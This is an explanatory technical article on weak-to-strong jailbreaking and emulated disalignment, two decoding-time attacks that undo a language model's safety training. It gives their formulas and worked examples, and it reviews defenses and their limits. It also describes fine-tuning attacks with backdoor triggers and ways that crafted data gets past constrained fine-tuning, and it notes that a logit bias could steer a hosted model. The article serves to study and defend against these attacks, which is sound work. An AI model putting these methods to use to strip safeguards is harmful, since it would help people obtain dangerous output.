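# Defenses against weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment

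## How the two attacks work and what they depend on

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment (ED) are two ways to undo a language model's safety training while the model generates text. A jailbreak is any method of getting a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse. These two combine the model's predictions with those of other language models and leave its parameters unchanged, whereas most jailbreaks reword the request or train the model further. Both became public in early 2024. A defense against them can be part of the model's training, part of the service that hosts it, or a decision by the developer not to release its parameters.

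A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers often work with the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, because they turn multiplication and division into addition and subtraction.

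Developers usually build a chat assistant in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples or human ratings, turns the base model into an aligned model, which is helpful and refuses harmful requests. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters and run it. Meta released both base and aligned versions of its Llama-2 models this way in 2023.

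The arithmetic behind both attacks began as a research tool. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) treated the effect of fine-tuning as a "behavior delta", the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities minus the base model's. Adding the delta from a pair of Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters (7B) to the log-probabilities of the 70B base model made the larger model behave roughly as if it had been fine-tuned. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to make the 70B base model safer, reducing its rate of toxic output on one test from 67.4% to zero. The method can also make a model less safe, which is how both attacks use it.

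### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking

The attack uses three models: the large aligned model that is the target, a small aligned model, and a small unsafe one. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, mostly obtained the unsafe model by fine-tuning the small aligned one on harmful answers, which is cheap at that size. At every step all three models see the same request and the same reply so far. The attack then multiplies the target's probability for each possible next token *y* by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities:

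attacked(*y*) ∝ target(*y*) × [unsafe(*y*) / safe(*y*)]^α

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results are then divided by their total to make them add up to one. The exponent α sets how strongly the target is pushed, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged.

A made-up example with only two possible tokens, "refuse" and "comply", shows how much the attack can change the target's output. Suppose the large target model gives "comply" a probability of 10%, the small unsafe model 90% and the small safe model 1%. The odds of "comply", meaning its probability divided by that of "refuse", are then 1 to 9 for the target, 9 to 1 for the unsafe model and 1 to 99 for the safe model. At α = 1, the attack multiplies the target's odds by the unsafe model's odds divided by the safe model's, which is 9 × 99 = 891. The target's odds become 891 × 1/9, or 99 to 1, so it now complies with a probability of 99%.

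If a stricter target in the same illustration gave "comply" a probability of only 0.1%, its odds would be 1 to 999, and the attack would raise the probability to about 47%. Doubling α would square the factor of 891 and bring the probability back above 99%. A developer who only makes refusal more likely therefore makes the attack harder, but the attacker can compensate by increasing α.

Where the two small models assign the same probability to a token, their ratio is 1 and the large model's own probability is unchanged. This matters because the attacker wants the large model's knowledge, not the small one's. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. On their main set of harmful requests, the small unsafe Llama-2 model scored 3.47 and the attacked 70B model scored 4.07. Running the two small models added only about a fifth to the computation.

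### Emulated disalignment

ED needs no unsafe model and no training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, start from a base model and its own aligned version, and sample each token in proportion to

base(*y*)^(α+1) / aligned(*y*)^α

The attacker pushes the base model's predictions away from the outputs the aligned model favors, and the push is stronger the more firmly the aligned model refuses. Suppose the base model is evenly split between "comply" and "refuse", while the aligned model gives "comply" 1%. At α = 1, the attack's odds of "comply" are 1² divided by 1/99, or 99 to 1. If the aligned model gives "comply" only 0.1%, the odds rise to 999 to 1.

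The formula comes from a standard account of fine-tuning, in which training maximizes a reward *r* minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the solution, the aligned model's probability for a reply is proportional to the base model's probability times e^*r*. Anyone with both models can therefore recover the reward, up to a constant, as log aligned − log base. For a safety-trained model, this is a reward for safe replies. An attacker who wanted to train a harmful model could minimize it, and the solution to that reversed problem is base × e^(−α*r*), which is the ED formula. ED samples from this solution directly, without any training.

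The derivation is exact for whole replies, but ED applies it one token at a time, which is an approximation. To measure the loss, Zhou and colleagues trained a series of models to different degrees of safety, attacked each with ED, and compared the results with models actually trained to be harmful. Over most of the range, the safer a model was, the more harmful ED made it, and ED did more damage than the real training. The pattern broke down for the safest models, which tended to produce short replies of little use under ED, and real training for harm worked much better. Raising α too far had a similar effect on ordinary open-weight models, whose harmfulness rose at first and then declined.

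### Why the first few tokens matter

Both attacks act on every token, but the first few decide much of the outcome. This is because of what *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls shallow alignment, which changes the base model's predictions mainly over the opening tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a refusal.

Their evidence is the KL divergence between the models' predictions at each position. For two distributions P and Q, the divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of P(*y*) × log[P(*y*)/Q(*y*)]. It is zero when the two agree, and about 2.2 between the small safe and small unsafe models in the example above. Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, fed these answers token by token to aligned and base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma (a Google model), and compared the predictions. The divergence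 was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Zhao and colleagues found the same decline between safe and unsafe Llama-2 models across 500 samples. They also found that the safe and unsafe models shared about half of their ten most likely tokens at the start of the reply and more than 60% later.

If a model's safety depends on the first words of its reply, then replacing those words should remove it. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling, which means supplying the start of the model's reply. As they supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of requests that the aligned models answered rose from near zero to over 50%. The opening could also make a model safer. The Llama-2 base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with an apology and the start of a refusal. In weak-to-strong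 jailbreaking, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an automated variant of prefilling, the small models steer the opening and the large model continues in the same vein.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training affects mainly the start of a reply because of the data it uses. People who write example answers do not begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can already predict the rest of it, and tokens that a model already predicts well produce only small updates to its parameters. Their proof is idealized because it assumes that later tokens are almost certain, whereas in their measurements on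 Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5. They also show that how far training reaches into the reply is only part of the problem, since a short harmful passage placed well inside a refusal can turn the rest of the reply harmful.

Later models still have this weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% in a range of open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. The opening also matters when repairing unsafe models. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) blended a small aligned model's predictions into the opening of replies from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, and three blended steps were enough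 to raise refusals on one benchmark from about 30% to 93%.

Alignment does not have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to answer. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first tokens.

### How strong the attacks were

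In 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99% for the aligned Llama-2 models with 13B and 70B parameters on two sets of harmful requests. ASR is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. Without the attack, the two models answered 1.3% and 0.2% of the larger set.

The measure is loose because it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By this standard, the aligned 20B model from the Chinese InternLM family answered 92.1% of the requests with no attack, so the 100% it reached under attack means little. The Llama-2 result is much more reliable, because those models had an ASR near zero before the attack and because GPT-4's harmfulness ratings rose along with the ASR.

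Zhou and colleagues tested ED on four pairs of 7B models. They used three collections of user queries, split each into harmful and harmless queries, and had two automated classifiers judge the replies, which makes 48 combinations. ED had the highest rate of harmful replies in 43 of them. For Llama-2, ED's average rate was 37.0%, compared with 21.3% for the base model under a malicious instruction and 2.1% for the aligned model under such an instruction. Half of the queries behind these averages were harmless, which lowers the rates. On harmful queries alone, one classifier flagged between 48% and 60% of ED's replies, depending on the collection.

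Weak-to-strong jailbreaking turns a model that almost never complies with harmful requests into one that almost always does, whereas ED starts with a base model that already produces some harmful output and makes it considerably more harmful. ED's percentages don't show how it would compare on Zhao and colleagues' test.

### What the attacks need

Both formulas take probabilities as input, so the attacker must be able to see them at every step, choose the next token, and feed it back. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. Companies that offer models over the internet usually show less, and Zhao and colleagues call an attack on such models feasible in theory but unverified. The protection a hosted service gains by restricting log-probabilities depends on how few an attacker needs. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 using only the five highest log-probabilities at each step, though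 their purpose was the harmless one of updating its knowledge.

The models must also share a vocabulary, since the formulas compare probabilities for the same token. In 2024 this largely limited an attacker to models from one family, but it is a weaker barrier now. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts a model's predictions about tokens into predictions about single bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that models with different vocabularies can be used together. Chawla and colleagues instead translate one model's likeliest tokens into the other's vocabulary. Both methods serve harmless purposes, and neither paper tests the two attacks, but relying on incompatible vocabularies as a defense would now be risky.

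Both attacks depend more on suitable companion models. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking works far better with a purpose-made unsafe model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary small base model, the ASR on the larger set of requests dropped to 39.8% for the 13B target and 35.7% for the 70B one. The unsafe model's size matters less, since one with 1.3B parameters still brought the 70B target's ASR to 74%. ED needs both a base model and an aligned model to push away from, so Zhou and colleagues warn about the release of such pairs. The aligned model need not be derived from that base model. Llama-2's base model was almost as harmful when paired with Vicuna, an aligned model derived from Llama-1, as with its own chat version.

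Finally, both attacks need a model they can steer. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking needs an aligned model that keeps some probability on compliance in its opening tokens and then continues whatever it has begun. Training defenses try to change this behavior, but ED is harder for them to address. ED steers the base model, which has had no safety training, and an aligned version that refuses more firmly may only give the attacker a larger difference between the two models to exploit.

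## Training the model to resist: gradient ascent and safety recovery examples

A developer can try to train an aligned model so that a harmful opening no longer leads to a harmful reply. One method, gradient ascent, makes harmful answers less likely. Another trains the model on safety recovery examples, in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal. The only direct test of either method against the two attacks appears to be Zhao and colleagues' trial of gradient ascent against weak-to-strong jailbreaking. The rest of the evidence comes from related attacks and from the arithmetic of the two attacks.

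### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss on each example, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text. Gradient ascent instead increases the loss, making the text less likely. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the aligned 13B Llama-2 model, using 200 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and stopped after 100 steps. Gradient ascent has no natural end point, because the loss keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, and a long run can damage a model's ability to write at all.

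The short run reduced accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 32.22% to 31.46% with one worked example in the prompt, and from 35.03% to 34.95% with three. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 0.04.

Gradient ascent protected much better against some attacks than others. It cut the ASR by 20 to 40 percentage points for jailbreaks that only vary the decoding settings, which control how randomly the software picks tokens. For weak-to-strong jailbreaking, it cut the ASR by 5 to 10 points, from about 99% against the undefended model to roughly 89% to 94%. In their introduction, Zhao and colleagues put the reduction at 20%, which matches the low end for decoding settings but overstates the result for their own attack.

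The odds example from the previous section helps explain the difference. An attack on decoding settings can use only the target's own probabilities, so it works less well when "comply" becomes rare. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking uses two other models, which in the example multiply the odds of "comply" by 891, so even the stricter target complied about half the time. To keep the attacked model's compliance rate at 1%, the developer would have to reduce the target's own odds of complying to about 1 in 88,000. If the attacker then doubled α, the required odds would be about 1 in 79 million.

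Because this ASR only checks for stock refusal phrases, it may understate how well gradient ascent worked. A defended model that rambles or gives a useless answer is scored as unsafe, just like one that gives real instructions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that asking unchanged requests several times had an apparent success rate of 100% under a refusal-phrase check, but 50% when a language model judged the answers.

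The results also do not show whether gradient ascent removed harmful knowledge from the model or only made the model less likely to output it. This matters for weak-to-strong jailbreaking because the attacker relies on the large model for the content of the answer. A model that had lost the knowledge would be of little use to the attacker even if it complied every time. Testing for this loss would require judging whether the attacked model's answers are correct and usable.

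### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues start from the way a model's probability for a whole reply breaks down. For a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *h*,

p(*h* | *x*) = p(first token of *h* | *x*) × p(rest of *h* | *x*, first token of *h*)

Safety training can bring this product close to zero by suppressing the first token alone. In the extreme case, the model never starts the harmful answer itself (the first factor is zero) but always finishes it if someone else supplies the first token (the second factor is one). Recovery training is meant to keep the second factor low as well, at many points in the answer.

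Each example combines a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The model sees the request followed by the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Qi and colleagues set *k* to zero half of the time and otherwise drew it evenly from 1 to 100. They trained the aligned 7B Llama-2 model to minimize

0.2 × average of [−log p(*r* | *x*, first *k* tokens of *h*)] + 0.8 × average of [−log p(*y* | *z*)]

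The first term covers only the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening. The second term, where *z* is an ordinary instruction and *y* is the original model's answer to it, discourages the model from changing its behavior on harmless requests. The recovery data had only 256 examples. These texts switch abruptly from instructions to an apology, which is rare in ordinary safety data.

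After this training, the model's predictions continued to differ from the base model's much further into harmful replies. Qi and colleagues then tested it against three attacks: prefilling, changes to the decoding settings, and GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request.

| Attack | Requests | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
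| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

HEx-PHI, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are standard sets of harmful requests. The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

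In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested recovery training separately on the same Llama-2 model. After the training, the success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 23.0% to 0.8%, and the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. The size of the GCG improvement is very uncertain because the 51.0% figure had a standard deviation of 42.9 points.

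The protection from recovery training weakens as the harmful text already in the reply gets longer. Zhang and colleagues started the replies of an aligned Gemma-2 9B model with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The original model refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests, and a version with recovery training refused 58.1%. Qi and colleagues' recipe uses harmful openings of at most 100 tokens, so this test went well beyond what its examples cover.

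Later training can also undo the protection. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma model on harmless instructions, and after 50 steps its refusal rate against 100-token harmful openings had dropped from 90% to 10%. Bach and colleagues had a better result on Llama-2. After harmless fine-tuning, their measure of harmfulness on AdvBench was 4.4% with recovery training and 21.4% without it, but their test did not add a harmful opening.

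Qi and colleagues tested neither weak-to-strong jailbreaking nor ED, and no later direct test seems to exist. Recovery training may help against weak-to-strong jailbreaking because the small models' influence fades after the start of a reply, and the target's own predictions then have more effect. At that point, a target with shallow alignment continues the harmful answer, but one with recovery training might refuse. If the small models multiplied the odds of continuing by 5 instead of 891 at 30 tokens into the reply, the target's 0.1% probability of continuing would rise to only 0.5%.

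This prediction assumes that the attacker's small safe model has shallow alignment. If the developer also gave recovery training to the small models in the same family, the safe and unsafe models' token probabilities would still differ much later in the reply, and the attack could steer the target there too. A developer might therefore weaken a large model's defense by releasing a well-defended small one.

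### Attacks that suppress refusals throughout

Prefilling sets only the opening of a reply, so the model can still change course afterward, whereas the two attacks discussed here act at every token. The closest published test is in *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025), which used an attack that forces a compliant opening and then lowers the scores of refusal words for the rest of the reply. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies to AdvBench requests.

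The attack succeeded on 92.6% of requests against the aligned 7B Llama-2 model and on 59.4% after recovery training. This improvement is much smaller than the one against prefilling, as one would expect, because recovery training teaches the model to return to a refusal and the attack makes the words of a refusal hard to produce.

Rachidy and colleagues' alternative, strategic deflection, reduced the rate to 34.9%. They train the model to sound compliant while answering a harmless question on the same topic. For example, when asked how to steal from a museum, the model explains how museums protect their collections. These replies contain no refusal words, so suppressing such words has little effect.

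To build the training data, they took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a harmless question. They then generated pairs of replies with the same compliant opening, one answering the harmless question and the other the harmful request. With 34 different openings, this gave 3,400 pairs. The training loss rewards the model for giving the deflecting reply *d* a higher probability than the harmful reply *h*, and has a second term that directly raises the probability of *d*:

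loss = −log σ(β log p(*d*) − β log p(*h*)) − λ log p(*d*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are constants. Training with this loss reduced the attack's success rate from 89.3% to 8.5% on a 3B Llama-3.2 model and from 94.7% to 13.1% on a 7B Mistral model. The more common direct preference optimization (DPO) only reduced it to 72.6% on the Llama model. Without an attack, the trained models still mostly refused harmful requests outright, although the Llama model's refusal rate fell from 95.8% to 85.6%.

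The comparison with recovery training probably favors deflection, since the forced opening closely resembles the openings in the deflection data. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking would also be a different test because it reweights every token instead of suppressing a fixed list of words. It could therefore favor harmful content over harmless content on the same topic, but its influence fades after the opening, when deflecting and harmful replies diverge. Rachidy and colleagues' experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

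### Other ways to reach deeper into the reply

Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' own method, does not change the model's parameters. In a chat, special markers signal the start of the model's reply, and aligned models have learned to decide at that point whether to refuse. The method inserts these markers again at intervals while the model is writing. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens separately from the reply, and the software stops the reply if they contain a refusal. In the other, a simple classifier uses the model's internal state at the markers to predict whether the text so far is harmful.

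On the 500-token test in which recovery training reached 58.1%, the first version refused 90.8% of requests and the classifier version refused all of them. The classifier version also held up better after further training. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still refused more than 99% of requests with 100-token openings. Each check adds about 25 milliseconds, and the classifier rarely stops harmless replies. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave the checks out. The method therefore suits a company that hosts a model, but offers little protection against attackers who download the weights to run either attack.

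A more recent method, described in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), deepens safety alignment by changing the order in which the model sees the usual pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Before this training, the model answers each request, and the request counts as easy if the answer is more similar to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training then moves from easy to hard requests in three stages. Compared with standard DPO on the same data, this reduced the success rate of prefilling from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B, from 41.6% to 29.1% on LLaMA-3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. The average across five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, but the five did not include weak-to-strong jailbreaking or ED.

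Kumar and colleagues also measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe replies at each position by subtracting the aligned model's log-probability for the next token from the unaligned model's. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average difference was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with their method. The aligned model was therefore about 27 times less likely than the unaligned model to produce a typical unsafe token with standard DPO, and about 8,000 times less likely with their method. This protects well against prefilling, but ED amplifies the same difference between an unaligned and an aligned model.

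### Why a safer model can strengthen ED

Hardening the aligned model doesn't change the base model that ED steers, and it can strengthen the attack, as Zhou and colleagues found by varying the strength of alignment. They fine-tuned a base model on conversations from a public human-preference dataset, then trained seven aligned models from it with progressively stronger safety rewards. They also trained seven models toward harm by reversing the reward. They applied ED to each aligned model at five values of α and had a separate model score the safety of all the replies.

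At the strongest level of alignment, however, ED did much worse than direct training for harm. Zhou and colleagues suspect that optimizing hard for harm requires planning over a whole reply, which a token-by-token approximation can't do. Treating this as a defense would be risky, because the attacker can compensate with a smaller α. Zhou and colleagues found that ED generally needed a smaller α to work on very safe models.

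These experiments varied the strength of ordinary safety training, so we can only infer whether their results apply to recovery training. That may depend on how recovery training changes the model. Suppose it moves probability onto refusal words in the middle of a harmful reply and scales down every other token by the same factor. The ratio of base to aligned probability is then the same for all the other tokens, so ED would not change their probabilities relative to one another. It would only make refusals rarer, and a base model partway through a harmful answer seldom refuses anyway. Recovery training would then neither help the attacker much nor protect against ED.

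Deflection could be worse because its training pairs share an opening and differ only in whether the content is harmful. The trained model's probabilities therefore contain a contrast between harmful and harmless answers to the same request. An attacker who reversed that contrast might push the base model toward more harmful content, not just away from refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

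Bach and colleagues used the same difference for defense. They calculated how much more the base model favored each token than the aligned model did, and subtracted a multiple of that amount from the aligned model's logits, which is roughly ED in reverse. This cut the success rate of four-token prefilling against Llama-3.1-8B from 47.5% to 0.2%. Because this method requires running two models at once, they then trained a single model to reproduce the effect, partly by having it imitate a teacher whose logits were 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. They also added a penalty on tokens that the base model favored. In a test with longer prefilled openings, training with this penalty reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 90.1% to 14.8%.

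This kind of hardening would probably neither stop ED nor make it much more dangerous. If a model matched the teacher exactly, its gap to the base model would be 1.2 times the original aligned model's gap at every token. ED against it would then produce the same output as ED against the original aligned model with α raised by a fifth, and the attacker could raise α anyway.

Zhou and colleagues leave defense against ED as an open question and suggest more robust alignment training as one possibility for open-weight models. Their formula limits how much that could achieve. At α = 0 the aligned model drops out and the attacker is left with the base model. The base model already gives some harmful replies, and training the aligned model can't make them rarer.

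## Limits a hosted service can impose: constrained fine-tuning and restricted log-probabilities

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control how customers fine-tune it and how much of its predictions they see. Constrained fine-tuning changes the loss so that customers' data cannot easily train away the model's refusals. Restricting log-probabilities withholds the numbers that both attacks use. Neither limit applies to people who run an open-weight model themselves.

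### How constrained fine-tuning works

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, and a customer can use this to remove the model's safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned 7B Llama-2 model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The probabilities of the opening tokens changed most, because the aligned model gives the first words of a harmful answer very low probabilities and training on unlikely tokens produces large updates.

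Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that holds the opening tokens close to the aligned model and leaves the rest of the reply freer to change:

loss = −Σ (2/β_t) × log σ(β_t × log[tuned(*y_t*) / aligned(*y_t*)])

The sum runs over the positions *t* in a training reply, and *y_t* is the token at position *t*. The model in training gives that token the probability tuned(*y_t*), and the original model gives it aligned(*y_t*). The function σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The constant β_t controls how strongly the loss limits changes to the probability of token *t*. With a very small β_t, the loss works almost like ordinary fine-tuning. With a large β_t, the loss is close to zero once the tuned model gives the token clearly more probability than the aligned model did, so raising that probability further barely lowers the loss. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second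 to fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens.

The gradient, which determines each update to the parameters, shows how the hold works. If *R* is the ratio tuned(*y_t*) / aligned(*y_t*), the loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for token *t* by

weight = 2 / (1 + *R*^β_t)

Training starts from the aligned model, so *R* and the weight are both 1, and the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. If training then makes every token of a harmful answer ten times as likely, the weight falls to 48% for the first token, 2% for each of the next four and 89% for the rest. After a hundredfold increase, the weights are 18%, 0.02% and 77%. Learning almost stops at the second to fifth tokens, though their weight never reaches zero.

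The constraint has no effect at the start of fine-tuning, so a few large early updates could stop the model from refusing harmful requests before the constraint takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore used a learning-rate warmup over the first ten updates.

### What it achieved

Qi and colleagues tried three fine-tuning attacks on the aligned 7B Llama-2 model. One used the 100 harmful examples. "Identity shifting" trained the model to present itself as an obedient agent that always agrees. "Backdoor poisoning" trained it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret trigger phrase. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after fine-tuning the model on the GSM8K training data. The table gives these results, along with results for versions of the loss that use the same β for every token or omit the warmup.

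| Test | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss | β = 0.1 throughout | β = 2 throughout | Constrained, no warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 88.9% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 0.5% | 29.1% |
| Identity shifting, ASR | 79.5% | 8.1% | 41.6% | 3.4% | 69.6% |
| Backdoor with trigger, ASR | 90.9% | 10.9% | 74.4% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 41.7% | 37.4% | 39.4% | 2.1% | 37.2% |

Strongly constraining every token is the safest setting, but it destroys the model's ability to do the customer's task. Constraining only the first five tokens keeps most of the protection, though Llama-2 still lost about a quarter of the accuracy it would have gained on GSM8K, where it started at 25.5%. On Gemma 7B, the constrained loss reduced the success rates of all three attacks from over 80% to below 10% without lowering GSM8K accuracy.

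Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and in this case warmup mattered more than the constrained loss. The attack success rate against Llama-2 was 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, a summarization dataset. It was 3.2% with both the constrained loss and warmup, 3.8% with warmup alone, and 23.1% with the constrained loss alone. Warmup alone did not help when the model was fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples.

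### Later tests

The constrained loss did worse on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several on 4,500 ordinary task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B trained for GSM8K, the constrained loss cut the ASR on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 71.3% to 10.9%, but on another set, HarmBench, only from 94.5% to 80.0%. GSM8K accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.6% before any, so the model had not improved at the task. Llama-3.1-8B did learn the task, but its ASR on HarmBench was still 78.5%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

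Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They also trained for much longer, with settings that imply about 7,500 small updates, whereas Qi and colleagues' attack with 100 examples needed at most 50 larger ones. The constrained loss slows the model's drift but doesn't stop it, so the longer training may explain part of the difference.

Their own method, PACT, constrains particular tokens instead of particular positions. It compares an aligned model with its base model on harmful requests and selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities alignment increases most, such as "I" and "cannot". During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to the aligned model's throughout the reply. A harmful training example can distort this comparison, because the aligned model also becomes less likely to refuse after reading a harmful opening. PACT therefore mixes in the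 aligned model's predictions from the reply without the request. With this method, the ASR on HarmBench was 29.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and zero for Llama-3.1-8B, and both models learned the mathematics task about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the harmful training examples were not designed to get around the defense.

Attackers who design their data around the defense can defeat Qi and colleagues' loss. Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, used the same β values on the same Llama-2 model and built an attack whose harmful content comes after the protected opening. With its trigger phrase present, the attack succeeded on 99.1% of AdvBench requests and 97.9% of HEx-PHI requests. Without the trigger, the rates were 1.2% and 1.5%, so a safety check before release would probably have missed it. A request counted as answered if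 any of five attempts produced a reply with the highest harmfulness rating, so these rates are somewhat higher than single-attempt rates. An attack using plain harmful data succeeded on only 3.8% and 12.7% of requests in the same test, but a filter had removed almost all of that data before training.

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, found the same weakness in two related defenses. One has the original aligned model write the first 15 tokens of each reply before the fine-tuned model continues, and the other forces every reply to a harmful request to begin with a refusal. Forced refusals reduced the success rate of earlier attacks that use harmless-looking data from 37–73% to 3–14% on Llama and Gemma models. The paper's own attack still succeeded on 29–74% of requests, because it makes harmful content more likely to follow a refusal. On an 8B Llama-3 model, it raised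 the share of harmful replies after a refusal opening from 3.7% to 65%. The attack also reached a 57% success rate on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### Whether it helps against the two attacks

Constrained fine-tuning does nothing against ED, which involves no training. It could affect weak-to-strong jailbreaking, because the attacker usually makes the small unsafe model by fine-tuning a safe one. In that case, the attack multiplies the target's probabilities by *R*, the ratio unsafe(*y*) / safe(*y*). Under the constrained loss, *R* grows only slowly at the second to fifth tokens once it has passed about ten, so a small model trained this way would change the target's probabilities less at those tokens. The attacker could make up for some of this by raising α.

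An attacker who has a small model's weights will fine-tune it with the ordinary loss. Constrained fine-tuning therefore helps only if the attacker can't fine-tune any suitable small model outside the service. Even then, the attacker can replace the unsafe model with an untuned base model, though in Zhao and colleagues' tests this lowered the attack success rate from at least 99% to between 35% and 40%.

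That drop probably overstates the protection. On AdvBench, the average harmfulness rating from GPT-4 fell only from 3.84 to 3.44 for the 13B target and from 4.07 to 3.36 for the 70B target. If 60% of the 13B model's replies had been harmless and rated 1, the average would have been at most 2.6, even if all the others were rated 5. If the ratings cover all replies, many of those containing a refusal phrase must still have been harmful.

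A company that lets customers fine-tune its large model has a more pressing reason to constrain training, because an attacker could use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals directly, without weak-to-strong jailbreaking or emulated disalignment.

### What different interfaces leave an attacker

A hosted service may return all the log-probabilities, only the highest few, or just the text. It may also let customers alter the logits. The formulas show what an attacker could still do under each option, but this is weaker evidence than a test.

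An attacker who had full log-probabilities and could choose each token could run the attack exactly as on a private machine. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues wrote in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that they knew of no commercial service that returned the complete set of logits.

A service that returns only the top few log-probabilities hides the tokens an attacker most needs at the start of the reply. If a model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.1%, that word may not appear among the top five, and the attacker can't reweight a token without knowing its probability. This protection is weaker for a model that refuses less firmly. Zhao and colleagues found that safe and unsafe models share about half of their ten most likely tokens at the start, which suggests that even a short list will sometimes include a usable one. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with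 five log-probabilities, but this is only partial evidence that a short list is enough for a jailbreak, since they had no refusal to overcome.

Some services accept a logit bias, a number the customer chooses and the service adds to a given token's logit before computing the probabilities. In logarithms, weak-to-strong jailbreaking adds α × (log unsafe − log safe) to the target's score for each token, and an attacker can calculate this amount from the two small models alone. A service that hides the target's log-probabilities but accepts a logit bias would therefore still allow the steering in principle. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, OpenAI allowed a bias on at most 300 tokens at a time, which limits such steering without ruling it out.

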